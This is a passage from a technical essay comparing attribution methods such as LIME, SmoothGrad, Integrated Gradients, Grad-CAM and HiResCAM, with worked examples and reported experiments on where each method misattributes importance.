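For the intact input and the empty one, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the linear model must match both outputs exactly. In the "not good" review, this fixes the constant at 0.5 and makes the coefficients add up to −0.4. The best fit is then +0.1 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", as in LIME with equal weights. The coefficients always match when there are two features, but they generally differ when there are more. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME and SHAP in different families, even though the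 two methods produce the same scores here by nearly the same procedure.

TREPAN, a method from 1995, shows that simplification doesn't have to involve attribution. It extracts a decision tree that imitates the whole model. A branch might depend on whether a loan applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a high income, no missed payments and a permanent job. The tree predicts what the model will decide for any applicant, but it contains no number for the importance of income. Such numbers could be computed from the tree in a separate step.

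Anyone who can query a model can estimate its gradients without access to its internals, by slightly changing one input number at a time and measuring the effect. For a photo with 150,000 numbers, this takes about 150,000 extra runs of the model. Access to the internals makes gradients practical for inputs this large, because backpropagation needs only a single backward pass.

### Eight methods as local approximations

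Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that eight attribution methods all approximate the model near one input with a simpler model, as LIME does. In their framework, an explanation is

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $x_0$ is the input, and $\xi$ is a random change to it, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ called the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered input, and $G$ is a family of simple models. For all eight methods, $G$ is the family of linear models. LIME's weighting by closeness becomes part of the neighbourhood, because giving close copies more weight has the same effect on average as drawing them more often.

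The loss has to be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood. Without this condition, the framework would cover any list of scores, because one could define the loss as the distance from that list and call the result a "fitted" linear model.

Han and colleagues use two losses. Squared error compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$, as in LIME. Gradient matching compares their gradients:

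$$\ell = \lVert \nabla_\xi f - \nabla_\xi g \rVert^2$$

Two models with the same gradients can still differ by a constant, so this loss meets the condition only up to a constant.

Plain gradients follow from adding random noise to the input and matching gradients. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, namely its weights $w$. The loss is therefore the average squared distance between $w$ and the gradients of $f$ at the noisy copies, and the $w$ that minimises it is their average:

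$$w = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)\big]$$

SmoothGrad computes this average as its explanation. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the plain gradient, $\nabla f(x_0)$. To get LIME, one multiplies the features by a random list of zeros and ones instead of adding noise, and uses squared error as the loss.

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. C-LIME (Continuous LIME) adds noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does, but fits a linear model to the outputs.

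The earlier example, in which either the muzzle or the ears are enough for "wolf", shows how much the neighbourhood matters. The model is $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, both regions have a value of 1, and the reference value is 0. By symmetry, they get the same score.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Score for each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Tiny noise added | Gradient matching | 0 |
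| SmoothGrad | Noise added (standard deviation 1) | Gradient matching | 0.24 |
| C-LIME | Noise added (standard deviation 1) | Squared error | 0.24 |
| Gradient × Input | All features scaled down very slightly | Gradient matching | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | 0.5 |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed | Squared error | 0.5 with equal weights, 0 with a very narrow kernel |
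| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features removed, weighted as above | Squared error | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Squared error, for the change in output | 0 |

The scores don't separate gradient methods from perturbation methods. Integrated Gradients agrees with KernelSHAP because both depend on what happens when the two regions are absent together. Plain gradients agree with occlusion because both leave at least one region nearly intact. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. Across 100 predictions, SmoothGrad and plain gradients gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input formed a second group.

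The framework covers all eight methods, but some fit only after adjustments. It requires $f$ and $g$ to take the same kind of input, but LIME's linear model takes a list of zeros and ones while the original model takes pixels or other numbers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true function approximation. For occlusion, they have to fit the change in the model's output rather than the output itself.

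### No explanation is best for every neighbourhood

One consequence of the framework is what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, G)$ be the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the simple model for which that largest error is smallest:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

By the theorem, however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, G)$.

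To prove this, we take the new neighbourhood to be the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The explanation's largest error on this line is then its largest error anywhere, and by definition no model in $G$ has a largest error below $d(f, G)$.

In the muzzle-and-ears example, any linear model satisfies

$$g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1)$$

The actual scores add up to 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the four errors must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.25 or more. LIME with equal weights is off by exactly 0.25 at all four points, so no linear model has a smaller largest error. Plain gradients correspond to a linear model that always predicts 1. This model is exactly right close to the photo, where LIME's is not, but it is off by 1 when both regions are missing.

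The theorem shows only that a simple model can't match a more complicated one everywhere, and the inputs in the second neighbourhood may be ones that nobody cares about. The more useful, practical lesson is that asking for the best explanation makes no sense without saying which altered inputs matter. This helps explain why methods disagree in practice, and why a test that alters inputs in one way tends to favour methods that alter them in the same way.

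### Weights or contributions

If the original model is linear, $d(f, G)$ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a check, which they call model recovery. A method passes if it can return the linear model's weights.

When the model being explained is linear, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return its weights $w$, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, $w_i x_i$. Han and colleagues confirmed this difference on 100 predictions of a linear regression trained on life expectancy data.

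The two kinds of answer can rank features differently. The linear wolf detector from the first section had a weight of 0.4 for pointed ears and 2.5 for snow. Suppose a photo has a value of 0.9 for ears and 0.1 for snow:

| | Ears | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients ($w_i$) | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| LIME with a reference value of 0 ($w_i x_i$) | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Gradients rank snow first because adding a little more snow would raise the score more than making the ears slightly more pointed. LIME instead ranks the ears first because they contributed more to this photo's score.

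Han and colleagues recommend methods that pass the check, which for continuous data are plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. That is good advice for someone who wants to know the model's weights, but $w_i x_i$ is more useful for explaining why a particular photo got a high score, so failing the check isn't necessarily a fault.

The failure occurs because the surrogate takes the list of zeros and ones as its input. If it took the altered feature values instead, LIME could recover a linear model's weights too. Switching features on and off has a more serious limitation, because it never tests the values in between. Suppose the model is $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and the input is $x = 1$. The output is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so LIME finds no effect, even though the gradient at $x = 1$ is $-\pi$.

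For images, the reference value matters as well. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if the model is linear in the pixels, with weight $\lambda_u$ for pixel $u$, LIME's coefficient for superpixel $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel and $\bar{x}_u$ is the filler. With a black filler, whose value is 0, the formula reduces to the weight times the pixel value. With the default filler, a superpixel of uniform colour gets a coefficient of zero, whatever its weights. The kernel width doesn't appear in the formula because removing a region from a linear model's input has the same effect whichever other regions are missing, so it doesn't matter which copies count most.

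### From gradients to LIME

The equal scores of SmoothGrad and C-LIME in the muzzle-and-ears example reflect a general result. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that the two methods approach the same explanation as the number of noisy copies grows, if both use the same normally distributed noise.

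C-LIME differs from ordinary LIME in several ways. It adds noise to continuous features instead of switching them off, gives all copies equal weight, and has no feature selection or penalty for complexity. What remains is an ordinary linear regression. If the noise in each feature is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, the coefficient of feature $i$ approaches

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

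where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input. A result called Stein's lemma states that, for normally distributed $a$, this ratio equals the average of the gradient $\partial f / \partial a_i$. That average is SmoothGrad's score.

One can get SmoothGrad's explanation from a model's outputs alone, without computing gradients. Access to gradients still helps in practice, since SmoothGrad settled on its final values with fewer noisy copies of the input in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues.

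Ordinary LIME for images has a similar, though only approximate, link to Integrated Gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the network with a linear approximation between the photo and its fully filled-in version, using the average gradient on the path between them. Putting this approximation into their formula for linear models gives

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - \bar{x}_u)\, \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big((1-t)\,x + t\,\bar{x}\big)}{\partial x_u}\, dt$$

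Each term in the sum is one pixel's Integrated Gradients score, so LIME's coefficient for a superpixel should be close to the total of its pixels' scores.

They tested this on 1,000 small images and 1,000 larger ones. For each image, they compared the five regions with the highest LIME coefficients to the five with the highest totals. They measured overlap as the number of shared regions divided by the number of distinct regions across both lists.

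| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Small | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | Small | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Larger | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Larger | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Larger | 0.35 |

Choosing regions at random on the larger images would give an overlap of about 0.05. An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared regions out of five, so in large networks the two methods are related but far from equivalent. The coefficients often differed considerably even when the regions matched. Where the approximation is good enough, it also saves time, since Integrated Gradients took 20 steps per image and LIME needed 1,000 runs of the network.

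Both links require a model with informative gradients. A random forest's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad would give every feature a score of zero, while LIME and C-LIME could still find which features matter.

### Why Grad-CAM is not one of the eight

Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM from their framework. Their appendix groups it with "model-independent" methods, whose attributions don't depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Such methods can't recover a linear model, so they can't count as approximations of it. For Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, the appendix cites earlier work on gradients of class scores and gives no separate proof.

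The argument probably concerns softmax. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to all class scores leaves every probability unchanged but adds $\nabla h$ to each score's gradient. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every photo can therefore have different Grad-CAM heatmaps.

This ambiguity is real, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM ignores the model. In the example with a muzzle map and a tail map, changing the weights in the head would change the heatmap. Plain gradients of a class score have the same ambiguity, yet they are among the eight methods. If the score itself is the function to explain, the two networks are different functions.

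The difference in inputs seems a better reason to exclude Grad-CAM from the framework, which requires a simple model that takes the same input as the original. Grad-CAM assigns its weights to feature maps inside the network, so those weights don't directly measure how changing a pixel affects the prediction.

One could instead treat the head as the model and the feature maps as its input. Grad-CAM's weights then have a natural interpretation. If we raise every cell of feature map $k$ by the same tiny amount $s_k$, the score changes at the rate

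$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial s_k} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = Z\,\alpha_k^c$$

Apart from the factor $Z$, each Grad-CAM weight is the gradient of the class score with respect to a uniform change in a whole feature map. Multiplying these weights by the feature maps resembles Gradient × Input. HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient, is Gradient × Input applied to the head and summed across feature maps.

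Even on this interpretation, standard Grad-CAM would fail the framework's condition because of the ReLU. Han and colleagues reject methods that discard the signs of gradients, which can never recover a negative weight. The ReLU causes a similar problem, since the heatmap in the muzzle-and-tail example would look the same if the network ignored the tail.

### What is left of the division

Gradient and perturbation methods don't give two distinct kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad uses gradients and C-LIME uses perturbations, yet their results converge, while plain gradients and Integrated Gradients can give quite different results even though both use gradients. It is more informative to compare the eight methods by how far the altered inputs are from the original and by whether the scores are weights or contributions.

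The two families are still worth distinguishing by the access they need, mostly because some users can only query a model. Access also determines what an explanation can score. LIME scores parts of the input that the user has chosen, while Grad-CAM scores positions in a layer of the network.

The methods also differ in whether they fit a surrogate model. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method, and points out that only LIME works in two stages. LIME first approximates the original model and then interprets the approximation, so its coefficients mean little if the linear model fits badly. Grad-CAM and masking assign importance directly from the original model. Grad-CAM also approximates when it averages gradients, but it doesn't produce a second model whose outputs one could compare with the original's.

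LIME's surrogate model makes predictions that a user can check, for instance by deleting words from the forum message about atheism, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap makes no such predictions. An extracted decision tree makes predictions for every possible input, so users can test it far more widely than a linear model fitted around one photo.

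## When Grad-CAM highlights what the model did not use

A Grad-CAM heatmap can colour a part of the photo that had no effect on the class score. This happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients, and the argument has three premises:

1. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so it treats a detected pattern the same way wherever in the photo it occurs.
2. The layers after the feature maps may treat positions differently. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell, so a pointed ear could raise the wolf score in the upper half of the photo and have no effect in the lower half.
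3. What a cell contributes to the score depends on how the later layers use that cell, whatever the average for the whole map is.

A cell can therefore get a strong colour without having contributed anything.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map, $A$, and the head is a single linear layer with one weight per cell, $W$:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

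The class score is $4 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 2 - 3 \times 1 = 3$. The head is linear, so the gradients are the weights themselves, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 0.5, whereas the head multiplied each cell by its own weight:

$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{true contributions} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & -3 \end{bmatrix}$$

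Grad-CAM colours the top-right cell, which the head does not use. It gives its second-strongest colour to the bottom-right cell, which lowered the score by 3, and its weakest to the bottom-left cell, which raised the score by 2. The ReLU changes nothing, because all four Grad-CAM values are positive.

The heatmap here is the feature map at half strength. If the bottom-right weight were −3 instead of −1, the weights would average zero and the heatmap would be blank. Grad-CAM can scale a feature map or flip all its signs, but it can't change some cells and leave others alone. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this as a general limitation.

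LIME would get this example right if it treated the four cells as its features and set them to zero one at a time. The score falls by 4 without the top-left cell and by 2 without the bottom-left one. It stays the same without the top-right cell and rises by 3 without the bottom-right one. These are the true contributions, and since the head is linear, LIME would find them at any kernel width. (In practice, LIME alters the photo instead of the feature maps, so removing one superpixel can change many cells at once.)

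### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's solution, HiResCAM, uses each cell's own gradient instead of the average:

$$H^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

It comes with a guarantee for networks that end in one fully connected layer. At the last convolutional layer of such a network, HiResCAM highlights exactly the positions that raised the class score. The proof is short. The score is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant,

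$$S_c = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b$$

so the gradient for each cell is its weight, $w^k_{ij}$. Multiplying the two gives the very term that the network added to the score. In the four-cell example, HiResCAM computes the true contributions, and the ReLU then blanks the −3.

The guarantee doesn't cover heads with several layers, such as VGG's. In the earlier example where either the muzzle or the ears were enough for the full score, both gradients were zero, so HiResCAM's heatmap would be as blank as Grad-CAM's. But half of the guarantee holds for any head. HiResCAM never colours a cell that the later layers can't use, because that cell's gradient is zero.

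To measure Grad-CAM's error in trained networks, Draelos and Carin adapted two common networks to end in one fully connected layer. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photos with outlined objects of 20 kinds. Grad-CAM's heatmaps differed from the true contributions for every kind of object, with average distances between 0.63 and 3.03, where 0 is a perfect match. HiResCAM's distance was 0 because it computes the true contributions by definition.

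People may still prefer the Grad-CAM heatmaps. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, with one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM for the same prediction. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's heatmap as the more focused one in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines. This probably helps explain why the problem took four years to be discovered. Localisation tests give a higher score to a heatmap that covers the whole sofa, even if the network used only an armrest.

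In medicine, the error could make a good model look bad. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, so a doctor might conclude that the network had relied on the wrong organ. They don't report how often Grad-CAM makes this error.

### A network with no access to part of the photo

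With most networks, nobody knows for certain which regions the model used. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, avoided this problem by building a network that can't use the bottom of the photo. They removed the last pooling step from VGG, which left a grid of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all weights for the bottom nine rows at zero, and they trained the rest of the network as usual.

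The convolutional layers still mix information between neighbouring areas, so the upper five rows of cells contain some information from further down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these connections back to the pixels and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the photo, can't affect the output. The network is otherwise realistic, and its first five guesses included the correct label for 87.0% of ImageNet test photos, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

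They then made two sets of 100 images, with one animal in the usable part of each image and another of the same species in the unusable part. They made the first set by joining pieces of two real photos, and the second by having an image generator draw one animal on top of another. To measure how much of each heatmap lay in the unusable part, they divided the norm of that part (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole heatmap.

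| Method | Joined photos | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A heatmap with the same colour everywhere would get 49%, since norms involve a square root. Grad-CAM does better, but it still puts substantial colour where there should be none. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do little better even though they don't use gradients, because they too give each feature map a single weight. EigenCAM does about as badly as a uniform heatmap. It finds the dominant pattern in the feature maps regardless of how the head uses them.

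Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Half of the linear layer's weights are zero, so the network can't use the lower half of the image. The other weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has more than 20 pattern detectors, the average Grad-CAM value is above a certain positive number at any position where the image isn't completely black, including positions in the lower half.

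The theorem is weaker than it may sound. With random weights, the value at each position is equally likely to be positive or negative before the ReLU. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the average has to be positive. The theorem also applies only before training, so the experiment with the trained network is much better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same error with a different experiment. They arranged four photos in a square, with the same class in two opposite corners, and gave each photo its own head. Only one of the two matching photos could affect the score being explained, but Grad-CAM highlighted both. Occlusion and LayerCAM, which don't average gradients over a feature map, largely avoided this error.

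### Networks without the averaging error

Many popular networks, including ResNets, have CAM's two-step head, which treats all positions alike, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap at the layer just before pooling. The second premise of the argument is false for such a network. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on ImageNet photos and got practically identical scores on every measure.

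Choosing a slightly different layer can easily bring the error back. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling step. The ReLU blocks the gradient at some cells but not others, so the gradients at the last convolutional layer are no longer uniform. Someone who follows the standard advice to use the last convolutional layer may therefore get different heatmaps from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM even on a ResNet.

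Other networks have no such pooling step. Face recognition networks usually keep a separate weight for each position, since an eye and a chin are in predictable places. Zhang and Günther tested Grad-CAM on a network that decides whether a frontal photo and a profile photo show the same person. They removed the highlighted pixels step by step and averaged the network's accuracy over all the steps. Removing important pixels should reduce accuracy, so a lower average is better. The average was 74.9% with Grad-CAM and 59.3% with a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient. The error from averaging gradients seems to have a large practical effect in this kind of network.

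### Replies and repairs

Cai partly defends averaging on the grounds that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps still reliably record where each pattern is. Averaging loses some accuracy about individual cells and relies more on the feature maps. This could be worthwhile when the head has several layers and single gradients are a poor guide to what a cell contributed, but it wasn't in the four-cell example, where the gradients were exact.

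Cai's results for VGG fit this defence. Across 50,000 ImageNet photos, keeping only the highlighted areas reduced the network's confidence by an average of 22.7% with Grad-CAM and 25.1% with HiResCAM. Hiding the highlighted areas reduced it by 38.7% with Grad-CAM and 35.7% with HiResCAM. Grad-CAM did slightly better on both tests, but its heatmaps also covered slightly more of the photo, which would help it on both even if it were no more faithful.

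Cai also proposes ShapleyCAM, which corrects the gradients for how quickly they change. The standard version still averages the corrected gradients over each feature map, so it doesn't remove the error. It also made almost no difference on VGG, where hiding the highlighted areas reduced confidence by 38.8% instead of 38.7%.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* proposes a compromise between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The gradients can be arranged in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. HiResCAM uses the table as it is, while Grad-CAM replaces every number with its column's average. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition, a standard method for breaking a table into a sum of simple patterns, and keeps only the few strongest patterns. The table in the four-cell example has only one column and therefore only one pattern, so the method would give the same correct result as HiResCAM.

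The paper proves that Grad-CAM's table is never closer to the real gradients than the single strongest pattern is. The two are equally close only if that pattern is the same at every position. The paper also reports how well each method located tumours in brain scans and objects in everyday photos. "Lift" is the share of the heatmap that falls inside the target, divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform heatmap has a lift of 1.

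| Method, using one layer | Lift, brain scans | Lift, everyday photos |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 1.63 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2.19 | 1.72 |

These results are good for someone who wants to find tumours, but they don't show that SVD-Fusion CAM is more faithful than HiResCAM. By the paper's measure of error, HiResCAM has zero error because it keeps all the gradients. The strongest pattern accounts for only 30–35% of the sum of the table's squared values, and the first five together account for at most 69%. SVD-Fusion CAM therefore discards much of the information about how the score responds to each cell, which makes its heatmaps more concentrated on the target.

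### From cells to pixels

These repairs concern only the grid. When software enlarges the grid, it places each cell's colour over the block of pixels at the same relative position. But a cell's value depends on a wider area of the photo, called its receptive field.

In the network with no access to the bottom of the photo, the head can use only the top five rows of cells. These lie over the first 80 rows of pixels, but the fifth row of cells depends on pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM correctly excludes the nine unusable rows of cells, and after enlargement its heatmap is always blank over the bottom 61% of the photo. Only the bottom 24% of the photo cannot affect the output. Pixels in the 37% just above it can affect the output but can never get a colour.

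The same mismatch could affect the wolf photo. A cell over the muzzle may get part of its value from the snow around it. Even if a method calculates that cell's contribution perfectly, the enlarged heatmap will colour the muzzle and leave the snow blank. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that, in the worst case, the heatmap can miss the pixel responsible for the prediction.

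How bad this is depends on how much the outer parts of the receptive field influence the cell. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) draws on earlier work that found a pixel's influence on a cell is strongest at the centre and fades outwards in a bell shape. Much of that 37% therefore probably has a weak influence. The paper proposes spreading each cell's colour over the photo in the same bell shape. This is more realistic than ordinary enlargement, but it assumes that influence has this shape in every photo.

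Zhang and Günther cast doubt on that assumption. They chose one cell at a time, changed the photo in small steps to push the cell's features towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a photo of a bear, some cells of a ResNet depended mostly on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In deep face recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. In a shallower network, cells depended on pixels closer to their own positions.

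Zhang and Günther conclude that Grad-CAM and similar methods are unreliable for deep networks. That seems too strong, because they illustrate this with only a few photos and found the relevant pixels with gradients, which can also mislead. But the problem does apply to ResNets, including those where the averaging error is zero.

### The dog that became an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, a photo changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The photo showed a boxer dog and a tiger cat. After the changes, VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat.

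The network had become practically certain that there was no boxer, yet the Grad-CAM heatmap for "boxer" still looked convincing. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial changes, but it could equally be evidence that the heatmap does not reflect the network's output.

Grad-CAM can still highlight the dog because it explains the boxer score, not the boxer probability. For these probabilities, the airliner score must be about 46 higher than the boxer score. If the boxer score was 12 before the changes, it could still be 12 afterwards, with the airliner score at 58. The network would then still be detecting the dog's features, and a heatmap that highlights the dog would correctly explain the boxer score. But the boxer score may also have collapsed, and the heatmap could look the same because rescaling gives even tiny values a strong colour. Selvaraju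 and colleagues report only the probabilities, so their result fits both possibilities.

Using the probability instead of the score would tie the heatmap more closely to the output. Cai proves that the two kinds of heatmap are related by

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

where $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM grid for the score of class $c$ before the ReLU and $P_c$ is that class's probability. For "boxer" in the altered photo, this is roughly the boxer grid minus the airliner grid, multiplied by $10^{-20}$. The heatmap would be practically blank, as one might expect for a class that the network has ruled out, provided the software doesn't rescale it.

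Unfortunately, the heatmap for "airliner" would be nearly blank too. When one class has almost all the probability, every other $P_k$ is close to zero, and so is the whole sum. Cai gives a real example in which a ResNet was almost completely certain that a photo showed an axolotl, a kind of salamander, and the heatmap based on the probability failed to highlight it. Cai's solution is to explain the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability, which gives

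$$E_c + \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

This doesn't vanish when one class has nearly all the probability. For "boxer" in the altered photo, it is about twice the boxer grid, minus the airliner grid, so the dog would stay coloured only where its boxer value is more than half its airliner value.

The original result counts as robustness for someone who wants to find the dog. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network predicted "airliner", and the published figure doesn't include a heatmap for that class. Grad-CAM does depend on the model to some extent, since it passes tests that check whether heatmaps change when the network's parameters are randomised. But a clear heatmap for "boxer" is not evidence that the network predicted "boxer".

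## When LIME's simple model misdescribes the original

LIME doesn't average gradients, so it avoids Grad-CAM's main error. But its coefficients belong to a small linear model, which may respond to the input differently from the original model for three reasons. The features may be unable to express what the original model uses, a linear model can't represent features that work in combination, and the altered copies of the input may differ too much from it. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, that any of these can cause a poor fit, so fixing one may leave the others.

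### Features that cannot express the reason

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". Suppose the model measures the average tint of the whole photo. By default, LIME fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour, so every altered copy is as sepia as the original. The output never changes, so all the coefficients are zero. If the filler is grey instead, the tint fades as more superpixels are removed. Each superpixel then gets a coefficient roughly proportional to its area, and the linear model may fit very well. Someone who sees the front of a house highlighted might conclude that the model recognises old houses.

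To explain this model, LIME would need a different feature, such as the tint, which it could switch off by giving the photo normal colours.

A similar problem occurs with text classifiers. The ELI5 documentation describes a classifier that uses a word at the beginning of a document but ignores it at the end. A surrogate with one coefficient per word can't express this. Using one coefficient per position solves the problem, but the explanations may be noisier and the surrogate may need more altered copies of the document.

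In other cases superpixels could express the reason, but the software draws them in the wrong places. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet to classify scanned documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two common superpixel algorithms, Quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, with regions that follow the page layout, such as the boxes text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

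| Regions used as features | R-squared | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, plus the background as one region | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Text boxes did best on insertion and deletion, and nearly best on R-squared. They also exposed a shortcut, an identification code that appears on many documents in this collection and gives away their class. Earlier studies had found that networks rely on this code. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC tends to merge such a small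 code with the paper around it.

This is good evidence that regions should suit the type of image. But if text boxes are the only features, LIME never changes the rest of the page, so it can't show that a network relies on ruled lines or margins.

Segmentation also affects LIME's explanations of other images. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) found that the highlighted parts of biological images varied strongly with the superpixel algorithm. Quickshift's results were the poorest match for the areas a person had marked. That comparison measures plausibility, so it can't show which algorithm gave the most faithful explanation.

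### Features that work together

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The film review was one example, since a single coefficient for "good" had to cover the word's opposite effects with and without "not".

The obvious reply is to fit a richer surrogate. Take the photo in which either the muzzle or the ears were enough for "wolf", and the version in which the network needed both. Let $z_1$ be 1 if a copy keeps the muzzle and $z_2$ be 1 if it keeps the ears. The two scores are then

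$$\text{either is enough: } z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2, \qquad \text{both are needed: } z_1 z_2$$

With equal weights, LIME gave each region 0.5 in both cases. A surrogate with an extra coefficient for the product $z_1 z_2$ fits the scores exactly in both cases. That coefficient also distinguishes the cases, because it is −1 in the first and 1 in the second.

However, a photo with 50 superpixels would need 1,225 products to cover every pair, which is more than the 1,000 copies that LIME makes by default for an image. Some interactions involve three or more regions and would need additional products.

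In their survey, Knab and colleagues list LIME variants that replace the linear model with quadratic models, decision trees or splines (curves made of simple pieces). Another method, Anchors, gives rules, such as "not bad" indicating a positive review. It's hard to tell which of these works best because half of the methods in the survey have no public code, and many papers compare their variant only with plain LIME.

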